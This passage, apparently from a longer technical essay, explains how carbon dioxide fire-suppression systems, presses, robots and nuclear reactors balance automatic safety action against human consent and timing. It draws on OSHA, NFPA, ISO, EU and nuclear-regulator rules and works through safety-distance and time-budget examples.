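This could work better than a countdown in the situation its designers had in mind, because the system would hold back the gas for as long as a slow walker needed to get out. However, it treated a closed door as proof that the vault was empty. The door was already closed when the person pulled the handle, so they had no time to leave. The handle had no label warning that it would release the gas, and the entrance had no sign. OSHA also found that the employer had not provided a pre-discharge alarm that met the agency's rules.

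Firefighters could not reach the employee until someone from the firm opened the vault. OSHA recommended a circuit that lets the handle start the carbon dioxide discharge sequence only if the door is open. This reduces fire protection very little, because the gas would kill anyone locked in with a fire. It does leave that person without a way to fight the fire, so OSHA also suggested intercoms, sign-in logs and a check that everyone has left before anyone closes the door.

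### How many people the gas has killed

Two related surveys counted casualties up to the end of the 1990s:

| Survey | Period | Incidents | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skaggs | 1940s to 1975 | 11 | 90 | 7 |
| Skaggs | 1975 to May 1998 | 40 | 56 | 85 |
| EPA | Before 1975 | 11 | 47 | 7 |
| EPA | 1975 to about 1999 | 51 | 72 | 145 |

The counts for the earlier period differ by 43 deaths, the number that Skaggs attributes to a plane crash that followed a discharge in the forward cargo compartment. EPA seems to have left those deaths out. For the period since 1975, the count rose as researchers found more records, from Skaggs's 56 deaths to 63 in an EPA draft of August 1998 and finally to 72. All of these figures are probably too low, because nobody was obliged to report such accidents.

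The causes matter more for timing than the totals. Skaggs lists causes for 37 incidents after 1975. In 14, the gas escaped during work on the carbon dioxide system, and in another 12, during other work nearby. Only three happened during a fire. On one US Navy ship, a worker fixing an overhead light lost his footing and stepped on the activation valve. On another, the USS Sumter, sailors skipped three of the four preliminary steps on their maintenance card.

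Fires are probably under-represented, since records of fire deaths rarely say which extinguishing agent was in use. Even so, the figures suggest that the evacuation countdown works fairly well in fires, which it is meant for, and that most of the recorded harm occurs in other situations. Lockouts protect people working on the valves, who are not helped by a countdown that starts when a smoke detector trips.

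A countdown also protects only the people in the room where it runs. At a hazardous waste store at the University of Iowa and at a car-parts factory, gas discharged in a test escaped into an adjacent area. Carbon dioxide is heavier than air, so it can collect unseen in pits and tunnels.

Neither survey counted people who died in fires because someone deliberately held back the gas to avoid killing them with it, an omission Skaggs notes in her own figures. The surveys also exclude discharges that hurt nobody, which are common. One aluminium company had about 600 discharges a year worldwide, according to EPA, so the number of deaths per discharge may be small.

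### The rules for buildings

Since its 2005 edition, NFPA 12 has required pneumatic delays and alarms, which work without electricity, on every carbon dioxide system that could endanger life, AXA XL reports. Electrical delays and alarms may supplement them but can't replace them.

The Idaho accident illustrates why pneumatic delays and sirens matter. An electrical countdown runs in the control panel before the cylinders open, so it delays only the releases that the panel triggers. It does nothing if a stray voltage, a hand lever or someone's misstep opens a cylinder. A pneumatic delay is in the pipe, so it delays the gas however the cylinder was opened. A pneumatic siren runs on gas pressure and needs neither mains power nor working software.

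The 2005 edition also prohibited new total flooding systems in normally occupied enclosures, with exceptions that the committee expected to be very rare. AXA XL explains that owners may keep existing systems in these enclosures if the systems have lockout valves, pneumatic alarms and pneumatic delays. Such upgrades have taken a long time. ORR Protection's *Fire Suppression Bulletin* (2019) was still promoting a programme to bring systems up to the 2008 edition.

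NFPA's (2019) draft revisions for the 2022 edition define a "normally occupied" space as one where one or more people are present under normal conditions. An electrical building that a crew visits for occasional maintenance would probably not qualify. The prohibition therefore might not have covered Building 648, in which case its workers would have depended on the lockout valve.

Someone may forget to reopen a lockout valve and leave the room unprotected. The same draft therefore requires both automatic and manual systems to monitor the valve's position, unless the local authority waives this. It also requires a full discharge test of each installed system, partly to check that the delays and alarms work. Cost and lost production are not valid reasons to skip the test.

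The current edition of NFPA 12 is the 2025 edition, listed in Intertek Inform's *Standard on Carbon Dioxide Extinguishing Systems* (2024). The updates described in Builder's Book's *NFPA 12, Standard on Carbon Dioxide Extinguishing Systems* concern how long to keep discharging gas around rotating electrical machines. The restrictions on normally occupied enclosures remain.

OSHA's rules are less strict about where an owner may use the gas. As EPA summarises them, 29 CFR 1910.160 covers fixed extinguishing systems in general and 29 CFR 1910.162 covers those that use gas. Neither prohibits carbon dioxide in occupied rooms. If the design concentration exceeds 4%, as it does in practically every carbon dioxide system, the employer must provide an alarm before the discharge and a delay long enough for people to leave safely, but the rules don't specify how many seconds. EPA thought the rules would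 probably protect people adequately only in a planned discharge, though it called this speculative.

The US military goes further in its guide specification, available through the building-guidance library WBDG, by telling designers not to specify total flooding with carbon dioxide for normally occupied spaces. Elsewhere it calls for lockout valves, key-operated switches that inhibit the discharge, visible and audible alarms, and a delay based on the worst case.

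### Ships ask for a head count first

On ships, the rules for large spaces put a person in charge of releasing the gas, although fast release might seem more important at sea, where the crew has nowhere else to go. The international convention on safety at sea, SOLAS, prohibits automatic release of extinguishing gas except in local application systems. US Coast Guard rules for passenger vessels similarly require manual control, except for systems with no more than 300 pounds of gas.

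Before releasing carbon dioxide into a large engine room, the crew typically leave, sound the alarm, cut off the fuel, close the vents and account for everyone. The master or chief engineer then gives permission, and a crew member operates two separate controls to release the gas. The Coast Guard requires both controls so that one careless movement can't flood the room.

This is a consent gate, so no gas flows unless someone approves its release. It has an advantage over any countdown because the officer knows from the head count whether everyone is out, instead of assuming so after a fixed time. The fire keeps burning until the gas is released, though closing the vents and cutting off the fuel limit its growth.

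Even after permission, the Coast Guard requires systems with more than 300 pounds of gas to wait at least 20 seconds after the alarm sounds before releasing it. The person in the earlier example, who was 24 metres from the door, would not get out in that time, but after a head count the delay is only a backup for anyone the count missed.

Maintenance is still a weak point. During a test on the cargo ship Cape Diamond, two people died because the crew had not cleared the engine room and the main discharge valve was not fully closed. For mobile offshore drilling units, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) now requires a lockout valve on any carbon dioxide system that protects spaces of more than 6,000 cubic feet and was installed or altered after 9 July 2013.

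### Abort switches and less toxic gases

Other extinguishing gases allow more human judgement. NFPA 2001 covers *clean agents*, gases that leave no residue and that people can often breathe briefly at the concentration that puts out a fire. The standard permits halocarbons, one group of clean agents, in normally occupied spaces up to the highest concentration that has no observed harmful effect. It also permits higher concentrations if there are means to limit people's exposure, with limits based on exposure times of up to 5 minutes (NFPA, 2023).

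Carbon dioxide systems often have an abort switch, which usually holds back the gas only while someone keeps it pressed. Anyone standing beside the switch can use it, so a person who sees that the smoke came from burnt toast can hold it while a colleague resets the panel. If they let go too soon, the gas is released and people in the room have only minutes to escape.

The same switch could be deadly in a carbon dioxide system. A person using it to hold back the gas for a trapped colleague would have to stay close to the danger, and if smoke overcame that person, the gas would discharge on both people. In Building 648, nobody could abort the sequence once it had begun.

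At high enough concentrations, clean agent systems can need the same three safeguards as existing carbon dioxide systems. If a design exceeds the concentration and exit time approved for normally occupied spaces, NFPA 2001 requires supervised lockout valves, pneumatic alarms and pneumatic delays, according to a committee document from NFPA (2023).

### When there is no time for a delay

Some fires grow too fast for an evacuation countdown. In a room where machines fill aerosol cans, a fire could destroy the room in 30 seconds. NFPA 2001 already allowed designers to omit the countdown for fast-growing fires. The committee's revision of the standard, published by NFPA (2024), allows them to omit it whenever a delay would increase the threat to life or property. The committee gives unacceptable damage to equipment or processes as one reason for omitting it.

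In exchange, a supervised valve must lock out the system whenever anyone is in the protected space. The committee says NFPA 12 also requires a lockout valve in such circumstances. The room therefore has immediate protection when it is empty but no automatic gas protection when someone is inside. A worker who enters for five minutes has to shut the valve first and reopen it afterwards.

Industrial Risk Insurers had earlier suggested a less drastic arrangement for rooms that are normally empty but where fires may grow fast. The system delays the discharge only while people are in the room and otherwise releases the gas at once. This keeps some fire protection for an occupied room, but it relies on the system detecting that someone is there, whereas a lockout valve relies on the person who enters remembering to close it.

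## Presses and robots that stop when a person comes near

A carbon dioxide fire-suppression system delays releasing its gas because the gas can kill people. Most factory machines protect people by stopping, which usually interrupts production for only a few seconds, so there is little reason to delay. Restarting the machine is more dangerous, and safety rules usually leave that step to a person.

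### Why restarting needs a person

A mechanical power press drives a heavy ram down onto a die to cut or shape metal. The US rule for these machines, 29 CFR 1910.217, dates from 1971, and eCFR's *Mechanical power presses* gives its text as of August 2026. Presses that can stop mid-stroke must have a red stop control that overrides all other controls. One touch releases the clutch and applies the brake, and the press then stays still until the operator uses the normal starting controls.

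A press needs power to keep its brake released, so the ram stops if the power fails, and the motor stays off until someone presses its start button. If operators feed a press by hand behind a light curtain, the press must still be able to stop after a control fault, but must not start another stroke until someone corrects the fault. A neighbouring rule in OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.217* requires a manual reset after anyone trips an emergency switch on mills and calenders, which squeeze material between rollers.

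Restarting carries the opposite risks to stopping, because a needless delay loses a little production, while a mistaken start can cut off a hand. A person must therefore consent before the machine restarts.

A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening, and it detects people only while they are blocking the beams. It no longer detects someone who has walked through and is standing beside the machine. If the machine restarted as soon as the beams cleared, it would start with that person inside. The usual remedy is a reset button outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see the whole zone. Pressing the button only makes the machine ready, and a separate command starts it.

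A reset button does not help if someone inside can press it by accident, or if a colleague presses it without looking. The current international standard on where to place safeguards, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), classes reset buttons as controls whose use can immediately increase the risk. Designers have to check that nobody inside can reach them over, under, around or through the safeguard. In a large robot cell with blind corners, designers can also add sensors that detect people inside, or a second reset button that the last person out must press first.

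Some older presses have a full-revolution clutch and can't stop once a stroke begins, so a stop control can't protect the operator. The US rule allows operators to start these presses with two hand buttons placed far enough away that nobody can reach the die before it closes. If the clutch has one engagement point, the required distance is based on the die taking up to one and a half turns of the crankshaft to close. At 60 turns a minute, that takes 1.5 seconds. A hand moving at 1.6 metres a second travels 2.4 metres in that time, so the buttons must be more than 2.4 metres from the die.

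Restarting also has exceptions. Some machines resume by themselves when a person moves away, provided that nobody can stand undetected in the danger zone.

### Turning stopping time into distance

A sensor on a press can't give a person time to decide, but it can be far enough from the die for the press to stop first. The basic formula for that distance is

$$S = K \times T + C$$

where $S$ is the minimum distance from the sensor to the danger, $K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, $T$ is the time from detection until the danger ends, and $C$ is how far a hand can reach through the beams before they detect it.

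The formula comes from ISO 13855, whose third edition came out in November 2024. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation*, an interview with the sensor maker's standards manager, traces it to a European standard of 1998. The new edition calls $S$ the "separation distance" and replaces $C$ with a "reaching distance", $D_{DS}$. It also has supplemental distance factors and methods for mobile machines. The old letters are still useful for a simple case.

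Suppose a press takes 0.25 seconds to stop, and the light curtain and controls take another 0.05. The approach speed is 1,600 mm per second. The curtain can detect anything at least 30 mm thick, for which the 2010 edition set $C$ at $8 \times (30 - 14) = 128$ mm. The distance is then

$$S = 1600 \times 0.30 + 128 = 608 \text{ mm}$$

Each extra 0.1 seconds of stopping time adds 160 mm to the required distance. If the brake wears until the press needs 0.35 seconds to stop, the curtain should be 768 mm away. If the curtain stays at 608 mm, a hand can reach the die 0.1 seconds before the ram stops. The worn brake takes up more of the available time, as the sticking valve did in the overfilling tank.

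The US rule uses the same hand speed, 63 inches a second, but its ordinary formula multiplies that speed only by the stopping time of the press. An employer who measured just the press in this example would get a safety distance of 400 mm. A hand that had gone 128 mm through the beams before detection would travel the remaining 272 mm in 0.17 seconds and arrive before the press stopped, because the curtain, controls and press together need 0.30 seconds. The US formula omits the curtain and control delays unless the employer includes them in the measured stopping time.

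ISO's formula covers only people aged 14 and over who are walking or reaching, and excludes running, jumping and falling. A worker who trips towards the die may move faster than 1.6 metres a second, one of the speeds ISO describes as proven in practical experience.

### Robots that slow down as people approach

A robot arm and a person can move towards each other, so a fixed distance would always have to be based on the robot's highest speed and longest reach. Robot engineers avoid this by using *speed and separation monitoring*, in which sensors track how far away people are and the robot changes its speed or path to keep the required distance. ISO calls the method "speed and separation control".

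In a simplified form, the distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C$$

The person moves at speed $v_h$ during the system's reaction time $t_r$ and the robot's stopping time $t_s$. The robot keeps moving at speed $v_r$ until it reacts, then travels a further $d_s$ while braking. Here $C$ also includes errors in measuring where the person and robot are.

As an invented example, suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to brake. The person walks at 1.6 metres a second, and the allowance $C$ is 0.2 metres. The robot has to begin stopping when the person is $0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09$ metres away.

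If the robot slows to 0.25 metres a second and brakes just as hard, the required distance falls to about 0.51 metres. Someone can then pass 0.8 metres away while the robot keeps working slowly, though at full speed it would have had to stop. A machine doesn't always have to stop to be safe, and ISO acknowledges that risk may be low enough while parts are still moving.

Slowing down also makes false alarms less disruptive, which gives factory managers less reason to disable the sensors. When the person leaves, the robot can speed up again without a manual reset because the sensors have been tracking them. This exception to manual reset depends on the sensors covering the whole area. If a person disappears behind a cabinet and the system registers them as gone, the robot can speed up while they are still within its reach.

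### Letting a pallet through

Before muting a light curtain at the entrance to a packing machine, the system has to distinguish a pallet from a person.

A common arrangement uses at least two extra sensors that a pallet blocks in a fixed order. Suppose they are 0.5 metres apart along a conveyor moving at 0.25 metres a second. A pallet takes 2 seconds to get from the first sensor to the second, while a person walking at 1.6 metres a second takes about 0.3 seconds. The controller can stop the machine if the interval is not between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds.

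Someone walking slowly beside the conveyor might match the timing, so another arrangement crosses two beams in an X, with the crossing point just inside the danger zone. A wide pallet blocks both beams as it approaches the curtain. To block both at once easily, a person would have to stand near the crossing point, and they would break the curtain before getting there.

The duration of muting should depend on the load. A pallet 1.2 metres long takes 4.8 seconds to pass through the curtain at this speed. The controller ends muting when the pallet has passed or, if the pallet jams, when a time limit slightly longer than the normal passage runs out. A limit of several minutes would reduce nuisance stops, but it would leave the entrance unprotected while operators tried to free a jammed pallet.

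While the beams are muted, the pallet protects people by filling the opening, with fences close to both sides so that nobody can squeeze past. An empty pallet leaves a gap above it, so a designer may need to mute only the lower beams. Where a load can't block the way, the machine must be in a harmless part of its cycle during muting. The US press rule allows muting only on the upstroke, when the ram is moving away from the die, for ejecting parts, checking circuits and feeding material.

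If a jammed pallet is blocking the light curtain, the conveyor can't move it out unless someone overrides the stop. A safe override works only while someone who can see the entrance holds down a control. Without such an override, operators may bypass a sensor with tape to get the line moving.

### Working inside the guard

A technician teaching a robot a new path may have to stand next to it while it moves. If the robot stopped whenever someone came near, the technician couldn't do this work, so the robot runs in a special mode that protects the technician in other ways.

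The technician carries an *enabling device*, usually a three-position switch on a hand-held control panel. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. Holding the switch allows movement, but starting it takes a separate command.

The robot also stops if the technician collapses, because they either let go of the switch or clench it. By contrast, letting go of the hold switch on a fire-suppression panel releases the gas.

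The robot also has to move slowly. The long-standing convention is no more than 250 mm a second. If the technician takes 0.5 seconds to react and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to stop, it travels at most 150 mm. At 2 metres a second it would travel 1.2 metres, which could be enough to pin the technician against a fence. Reduced speed gives a person enough time to use the switch, but it doesn't protect a second person who has gone in without one.

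Presses have a similar mode called "inch", which moves the ram in small steps. The US rule requires either two hands on the controls or a single control placed where the worker can't reach the die. On presses that start their own strokes, employers may not use inch mode for production or automatic mode for setting dies.

### Stops that keep the power on

For a press with a spring-applied brake, cutting the power is a good way to stop. For other machines it may prolong the danger or create a new one. The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, therefore distinguishes stop categories:

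| Category | What happens | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors is cut at once | A press whose brake applies itself |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine under power, then the power is cut | A heavy spindle that would coast for a long time |
| 2 | The motors stop the machine and the power stays on | A robot holding its position between tasks |

Suppose a spindle coasts for 60 seconds without power but stops in 5 seconds if its motor brakes it. At walking speed, a person covers 96 metres in the longer time and 8 metres in the shorter, so few workshops could rely on distance to protect people in either case. The designer can use a Category 1 stop and keep the door locked until the spindle is still, which means anyone who wants to enter has to wait.

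An emergency-stop button must produce a Category 0 or Category 1 stop. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the motors powered, so a control fault could make the machine move again. Designers also have to consider how losing power affects the load. An electromagnet drops a steel plate when its current stops, so it may need to stay powered after the arm has halted.

Stopping a machine can also leave someone trapped. If rollers have caught a worker's hand, stopping them prevents further injury but does not free the hand, so rescuers may need a way to separate or reverse the rollers. That movement is another restart, and someone who can see the hand should control it.

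### A restart in Alabama

In June 2016, workers at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Cusseta, Alabama, entered a robot cell to deal with a sensor fault that had stopped the line, without first cutting the power and locking it off. The machinery started while they were inside and crushed a 20-year-old woman, who died the next day. After a federal investigation, the company pleaded guilty in 2020 to wilfully breaking the lockout rule.

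A machine that has stopped because of a sensor fault may need only one signal to restart. If a worker clears the fault from inside the cell, that signal may return while the worker is still within the machine's reach. A reset button outside the cell would add a human check, but a colleague could press it too soon. If each of these workers had put a padlock on the power supply, the padlocks would have protected them whatever the sensor or the controls did.

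Lockout takes longer than clearing a sensor, so workers under pressure to restart a line have a reason to skip it. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that OSHA plans to reconsider which devices count and to publish a proposal by November 2026 that would probably include computer-based controls for hazardous energy. More people might isolate a machine for a two-minute job if the method were quicker. But the method would have to withstand the kind of electrical disturbance that released the gas in Idaho, where the crew had relied on a software "disable" function.

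### Presses that start their own stroke

On an ordinary press with a light curtain, the operator places a part in the die, withdraws both hands and presses a button to start the stroke. *Presence-sensing device initiation* (PSDI) removes the button. The curtain detects the hands going in and coming out, and the press starts when the beams are clear. If a hand returns during the downstroke, the press stops.

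PSDI saves time and spares the operator thousands of button presses a day, but the same sensor both starts and stops the press. If an ordinary light curtain wrongly signals that the beams are clear, the press still won't start until the operator starts it. With PSDI, the same fault could start the press while the operator's hands are in the die and prevent it from stopping.

According to EHS Today's *Machine Safeguarding*, problems with device sensitivity and control reliability in early equipment led to injuries, including amputations, before OSHA prohibited PSDI on mechanical power presses in the 1970s.

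In 1976 OSHA let Interlake Stamping of Ohio use PSDI as an experiment. OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021) reports that productivity had risen by 30% after five years, and that no worker was injured on the system in 26 years of use. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single company that knew the regulator was watching.

OSHA allowed PSDI generally in 1988 under paragraph (h) of the press rule, with conditions on almost every part of the machine:

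- The operator must deliberately set up the PSDI mode before the first stroke. If no stroke follows within a set time, 30 seconds at most, the mode switches off and the operator must reset it.
- The press must be able to stop in mid-stroke, and nobody may be able to pass completely through the curtain into the danger zone.
- No single failure or operating error may cause an injury at the die, and the controls must check themselves in every cycle.
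- A brake monitor must prevent the next stroke if the stopping time has increased by more than 10% or 10 milliseconds, whichever is longer.
- An outside organisation recognised by OSHA must validate the design, the installation and, every year after that, the working system.

The timer stops a press from staying ready indefinitely. If an operator walks away and a colleague reaches in ten minutes later to remove some scrap, the press must not start a stroke when the colleague's hand comes out. OSHA's guidance, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2023), approves only presses whose bed area is too small for a person's whole body to enter, because otherwise the light curtain could be unobstructed while someone was still inside.

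PSDI also needs a longer safety distance:

$$D_s = H_s \times (T_s + T_p + T_r + 2T_m) + D_p$$

Here $H_s$ is the hand speed, $T_s$ the stopping time of the press, $T_p$ and $T_r$ the delays in the sensor and controls, $T_m$ the extra stopping time that the brake monitor tolerates, and $D_p$ the distance fingers can penetrate before detection. The earlier press has a stopping time of 0.25 seconds, plus 0.02 for the sensor, 0.03 for the controls and 0.02 for brake wear. The times add up to 0.34 seconds, which gives a distance of 544 mm before adding $D_p$. The ordinary US formula gives 400 mm. The extra 144 mm each way adds nearly 0.2 seconds to the handling of each part, which reduces the productivity gain.

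The requirement for outside validation kept PSDI out of US factories. OSHA expected testing laboratories to provide it, but none ever applied for recognition. OSHA's review, summarised in the Federal Register (2004), attributes this to concerns about liability and to validation criteria that may have been too restrictive. A laboratory that validated a press might have faced a claim after an amputation, and the service would have had few customers.

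The review estimated that 40,000 employees worked on presses that could use PSDI, with an average productivity gain of 24.3%. It noted that PSDI was widely used in Europe and that the current US industry standard allowed it without outside validation. The Federal Register gives estimates of 64 to 211 amputations a year on presses, depending on the source and which machines it counts. These figures don't show whether PSDI would lower the number of amputations, since an operator who tires less may make fewer mistakes but also makes more strokes per hour.

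Interlake applied for permanent permission in 2011, withdrew because of the cost of OSHA's additional conditions, and removed its system in 2013. By 2021 OSHA knew of no plant still running mechanical power presses this way. In its 2004 review the agency had decided to update the whole rule, but according to Safety+Health, the update it planned in July 2026 will only remove the duty to report certain press injuries. OSHA considers this reporting a burden that does little to reduce injuries. Without the reports, it would be harder to find out how well any future change to the rule works.

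The technical conditions seem reasonable, since each addresses a way a clear curtain could be misleading. The validation requirement is harder to defend in its present form, because OSHA made permission depend on organisations that had no duty to take part, which in practice amounted to a prohibition.

### Safety functions that use machine learning

A camera trained to recognise people could distinguish them from pallets better than muting sensors, which infer a pallet from its size and timing. But the safety-distance formula requires a known response time and a known size for the smallest object the sensor will always detect. A trained model might recognise people in nearly every posture and still miss someone crouching in a dark hood. The camera systems ISO lists as safeguards instead compare the scene with a reference pattern or measure depth with stereo vision.

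The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international robot safety standard, sets reliability requirements for a robot's safety functions, whether those functions use machine learning or relays. A manufacturer can estimate how often a relay fails by testing many identical relays. But a trained model can misclassify a person as a pallet even when the computer is working perfectly, so hardware failure rates are a poor measure of the main danger.

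The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of products that need a third-party assessment before sale, not just the manufacturer's own declaration. One covers safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving", and another covers machinery with such systems built in.

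The regulation also bars self-evolving control systems from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times. The systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. After an accident, investigators could examine what the system had detected before it failed to stop, which they could not do with the log in the Idaho fire panel.

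The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputable. A narrow reading would cover only systems that keep learning in the factory. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term also covers models that finished learning before sale, because their behaviour came from training and can still be unpredictable. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, which would mean more assessments. The argument still has some merit, because a model that has stopped learning can misclassify a person in a situation missing from its training data. Such a model is easier to assess, though, because the assessor tests the same version that runs in the factory.

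The detailed requirements are still changing. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July 2026 and that it took effect three days later. The amendment moved machinery out of the part of the EU AI Act that would have applied directly. The European Commission must instead write the corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028, according to the explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

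EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that until then, manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act. A company that starts selling a self-evolving person detector in February 2027 will need a third-party assessment up to 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply.

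## Nuclear reactors and the 30-minute rule

Unlike a press, a nuclear reactor is still dangerous after it stops. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors* (2020), a set of requirements from the association of western European nuclear regulators, calls for a shutdown system that ends the chain reaction within 4 to 6 seconds. Just after shutdown, radioactive decay still heats the fuel at about 6 or 7% of full power, roughly 200 megawatts in a large reactor, and the fuel can melt if it isn't cooled.

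Nobody can usefully intervene in a shutdown that takes 5 seconds. Cooling has to continue for days, though, and eventually people have to refill tanks, switch pumps or open valves. Designers need to know how long cooling must continue without human action.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically, and then do their job without human help, if a fault could cause harm in less than about 30 minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), ONR's guide for its inspectors, explains the principles behind this figure. If people have to step in later, the plant's owner must show that the systems can run unaided for long enough.

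If the crew gives no instruction, the automated system therefore acts at once and keeps going. The crew can spend half an hour working out what has happened without making the plant less safe.

### The timeline in minutes

ONR divides the response to a fault into stages. In a hypothetical example, a pipe breaks and an automatic pump immediately starts cooling the reactor with water from a tank. The tank holds 90,000 litres and the pump uses 2,000 litres a minute, so the water lasts 45 minutes. Before it runs out, an operator must start a second cooling system from the control room.

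| Point | What it marks | Minute |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs the safety system | 0 |
| T1 | The control room receives an indication of that need | 1 |
| Tp | The crew has diagnosed the fault and is ready to act | 19 |
| T2 | The earliest time at which the safety case may count on manual action | 31 |
| Tc | The crew has finished the action | 37 |
| T3 | The last moment at which starting the system still makes the plant safe | 45 |
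| T4 | The plant is in a stable, safe state | 60 |

The *safety case* is the owner's documented argument that the plant is safe. The time budget runs from T0 to T3 and, in the example, includes two margins. The crew is ready 12 minutes before the owner may rely on it in the safety case, and it finishes 8 minutes before the tank runs dry.

In this scheme, T2 comes 30 minutes after the indication, or later if the crew needs longer to diagnose the fault:

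$$T_2 = \max(T_1 + 30,\ T_p) \qquad T_c = T_2 + t_\text{action} < T_3$$

If diagnosis takes 36 minutes instead of 18, T2 moves to minute 37 and the crew finishes at minute 43. This eliminates the first margin and cuts the second to 2 minutes.

Now suppose the diagnosis still takes 18 minutes but the tank holds only 70,000 litres, so T3 falls at minute 35. A real crew that started work at minute 19 would finish at minute 25, with 10 minutes to spare. The safety case still fails, because the designer can't assume the crew will finish before minute 37. Training the crew to diagnose faster would not help, so the designer has to install a larger tank or make the changeover automatic.

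ONR also recommends checking whether a small delay could suddenly make the outcome much worse. In the original example, the crew can act 7 minutes late without affecting cooling, but a 9-minute delay leaves the reactor without water.

### Why 30 minutes

The 30-minute figure is a design principle that makes owners build safety systems large enough to work without early human action. ONR states that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. A measured time would depend on the fault, the plant and the operators' support.

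The principle exists because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms before they understand what is happening. The risk of error falls as they get more time to consider what to do.

NRC's *Item B-17*, the US regulator's record of its work on this question, gives rough figures for the same idea. NRC staff assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. These were assumptions for a cost estimate, so they can't confirm ONR's reasoning, but they show how large an effect the staff considered plausible.

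A reactor built to the 30-minute rule is already cooling itself while the crew thinks, so the delay does very little harm, unlike in the waiting model. To give the crew that time, the owner has paid in advance for bigger tanks and more reliable pumps.

This reasoning gives no basis for choosing 30 minutes over 20 or 40. ONR also warns that available time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one. Poor displays or procedures can mislead a crew for hours.

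### When the clock starts

WENRA also uses 30 minutes, but it counts from the event that starts the fault, while ONR counts from the moment the operators receive an indication that the plant needs its safety system. ONR notes that these starting points are often nearly the same. They differ when a fault develops unnoticed.

Suppose a slow leak begins at minute 0 and the control room gets no indication until minute 20. WENRA's period ends at minute 30, when the crew has known about the problem for only 10 minutes, while ONR's lasts until minute 50. The UK version gives operators more protection in this case, although WENRA separately requires enough time for control-room staff to understand the situation.

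In January 2008, an NRC reviewer noted the same ambiguity in a draft about crediting manual actions and asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?"

Work outside the control room takes longer. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which ONR quotes, suggests that a conservative analysis might assume operators can act in the control room after 30 minutes and elsewhere in the plant after 60. ONR has no 60-minute rule of its own. If the control room directs the work, ONR expects the analysis to allow at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus realistic times for the remaining steps.

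For example, a field worker might need 3 minutes to receive instructions, 12 to reach a valve and 10 to open it by hand. With the 30 minutes for diagnosis, the total is 55 minutes. If the worker has to put on protective clothing and take a longer route, the journey might take 25 minutes, which raises the total to 68. ONR warns that 60 minutes may be too short even on a best estimate.

### Where a shorter time is acceptable

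The 30-minute rule suits power reactors because they are complex and their faults can be hard to diagnose. Owners of simpler nuclear facilities may argue that the rule adds little, but they have to justify departing from it.

ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already controlling the load when something goes wrong. Few faults are possible, the driver can recognise them easily, and the right response is always to stop. A safety case might therefore credit the driver with reacting in much less than 30 minutes. At a nuclear chemical plant, the right response to some faults may be for workers to make the process safe and leave, which can also take less than 30 minutes.

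These exceptions depend on the person having little to decide. ONR also asks whether other alarms and tasks are competing for the person's attention, so a control-room operator with one clear alarm and one button to press may not qualify.

Owners of reactors built before regulators expected so much automation may still rely on early manual action if they show that automating it is not reasonably practicable, that the crew has enough time, and that there is some margin for error. WENRA also requires owners to justify any early manual action the design depends on, and to have clear procedures that crews regularly practise in a full simulator.

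The rule does not apply when engineers estimate the probability of an accident. They use their best estimate of how long people take to act, because assuming that nobody acts for 30 minutes would distort the result. The rule also does not apply to severe accidents, which go beyond what the plant's safety systems must handle. ONR advises considerable caution about relying on quick human action in these accidents, because operators have experienced them only in exercises and limited simulations.

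The 30 minutes also don't restart whenever something changes. Once the crew has had that time to understand the event, later tasks need enough time, but not another 30 minutes each.

### The American search for a time limit

US regulators took up a similar question in 1978, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened item B-17 to decide how much time operators should have for safety actions and which actions to automate. At some pressurised-water reactors, for instance, operators had to manually switch the emergency cooling pumps from a storage tank to the water collected at the bottom of the containment building. After 22 years, the regulators ended their work on the question without setting a fixed time limit.

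In 1982, NRC staff estimated that more automation would cost $72 million and reduce the public's radiation exposure by 7,800 *man-rem*, the total dose across everyone exposed. About 5,000 man-rem of that reduction came from automating later actions. The staff expected people to make fewer errors in these actions, but assumed that automatic systems already performed 90% of the early ones. They acknowledged that a better analysis could change the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

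Meanwhile, industry engineers wrote a standard, ANS-58.8. Its 1984 edition gave designers simple time tests for choosing between an operator and an automatic system, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric. The NRC hoped to settle B-17 with a revised edition, which appeared in 1994. The times in that edition were minimums for plant design and not a basis for the times in procedures or training, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec.

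The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, rejected the plan. In a 1995 letter to the agency's staff, *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164*, they found "no technical basis" for the standard's minimum times. Comparisons with simulator exercises had not shown that the times were suitably conservative. Three members added that the staff had relied partly on experiments that had not been independently peer reviewed and whose data the staff had not been able to see.

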